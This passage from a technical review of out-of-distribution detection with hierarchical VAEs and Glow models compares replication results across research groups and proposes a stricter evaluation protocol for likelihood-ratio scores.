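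Huang and colleagues label an entire row of results BIVA, although Havtorn's group used the simpler model for the grey-scale datasets. For training on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the novel dataset, the same row lists 99, which matches the original ELBO result (99.2) rather than the ratio result (93.9). Copying published results is normal practice, but it can make BIVA's 89.1 against SVHN look like a result that several groups confirmed.

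Williamson's group come closest to an independent replication. They trained the grey-scale model with Havtorn's layer sizes but used a different distribution for the pixels.

| Trained on | Novel images | Havtorn and colleagues | Williamson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 98.6 | 91.7 ± 2.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Japanese characters | 97.4 | 98.7 ± 0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 99.8 | 100.0 |
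| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99.9 | 89.2 ± 8.8 |
| MNIST | Japanese characters | 99.9 | 87.3 ± 10.0 |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 100.0 | 98.7 ± 1.7 |

(Both columns use 1,000 importance samples, which is why the first figure is slightly higher than the 98.4 that Havtorn's group report with 250.)

The clothing results mostly hold. The MNIST results are weaker and much less stable. On MNIST, Havtorn's plain ELBO had already scored 100.0 on all three novel datasets. Layer sizes affect the clothing results too. With layers of 13, 6 and 13 coordinates, Williamson's score against MNIST fell to 56.9 ± 33.0.

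Li's group also trained a plain grey-scale model, with layers of 16, 8 and 4, and scored it with the adaptive ratio. Against notMNIST it reached only 85.3, far below the other two groups' results. *Resultant*, by the same lead authors, later used both ratios as baselines, with five random runs per result. This is more useful than single figures, but no separate group has replicated the adaptive ratio's results.

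Havtorn's group and Schirrmeister's group both published their code, so the main obstacle to further replication is computing time. Serrà and colleagues could not supply the code and models behind their rival compression-based score when Schirrmeister's group asked for them, so Schirrmeister's group could not recalculate the score on proper test images.

### Other kinds of data

Outside standard image collections, the evidence is sparse and mostly discouraging. Glow's final-scale score did little better than chance on the brain scans, and the coarsest level did not detect the change in Dai and Seljak's sky maps. In both tests the data differed in rendering or fine structure, so the results suggest a limit on what upper-level scores can detect more than a failure of the method.

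A fairer medical test would train the model on healthy scans and use it to detect disease in scans from the same machine. In speech, a comparable test would keep the microphone and background noise fixed and change the language or the kind of sound. Published tests of the layer ratio on medical images or speech are hard to find.

### An evaluation that would settle the matter

The experiment needs no new method, only the existing scores under stricter conditions. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, it could run as follows.

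1. Choose the level, layer sizes and loss using only SVHN and LSUN as novel images. Then freeze these choices and test once on CIFAR-100, CelebA, Places365 and Flower102. Repeat with other datasets in the first role, to see whether the same choices win.
2. Shrink every photograph with the same software, and publish the resulting files. Score resampled CIFAR-10 images as well, so that a detector that reacts to blur shows up.
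3. Set thresholds on half of the CIFAR-10 test images and measure false alarms on the other half. For the any-level rule, set one threshold on the most extreme rank. Report the share of novel images caught at 5 per cent false alarms alongside the AUROC.
4. Train each architecture at least ten times from different random weights and publish every run, including the worst. Train the Glows without Tiny Images.
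5. Compute all the scores that suit an architecture on the same trained models. For a VAE, these are the ELBO, the ratio at each level, the adaptive ratio and likelihood regret. For a Glow, they are the full likelihood and each scale's contribution.

Computing the scores on the same models makes differences between the scores easier to detect, because a bad run affects every score and its effect partly cancels in the difference between two scores' AUROCs. Comparisons between architectures or training losses, which don't have this advantage, would still need many runs.

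If the upper-level score, at a level fixed in advance, beats the full likelihood on the four held-out datasets in nearly every run, the gains do not depend on a lucky choice of level, dataset or run. If it does better only on SVHN and similar simple images, smoothness is the better explanation. At 200 hours per run, ten runs of one hierarchical VAE would take about twelve weeks on one card of the kind Williamson's group used, or just over eight days on ten.
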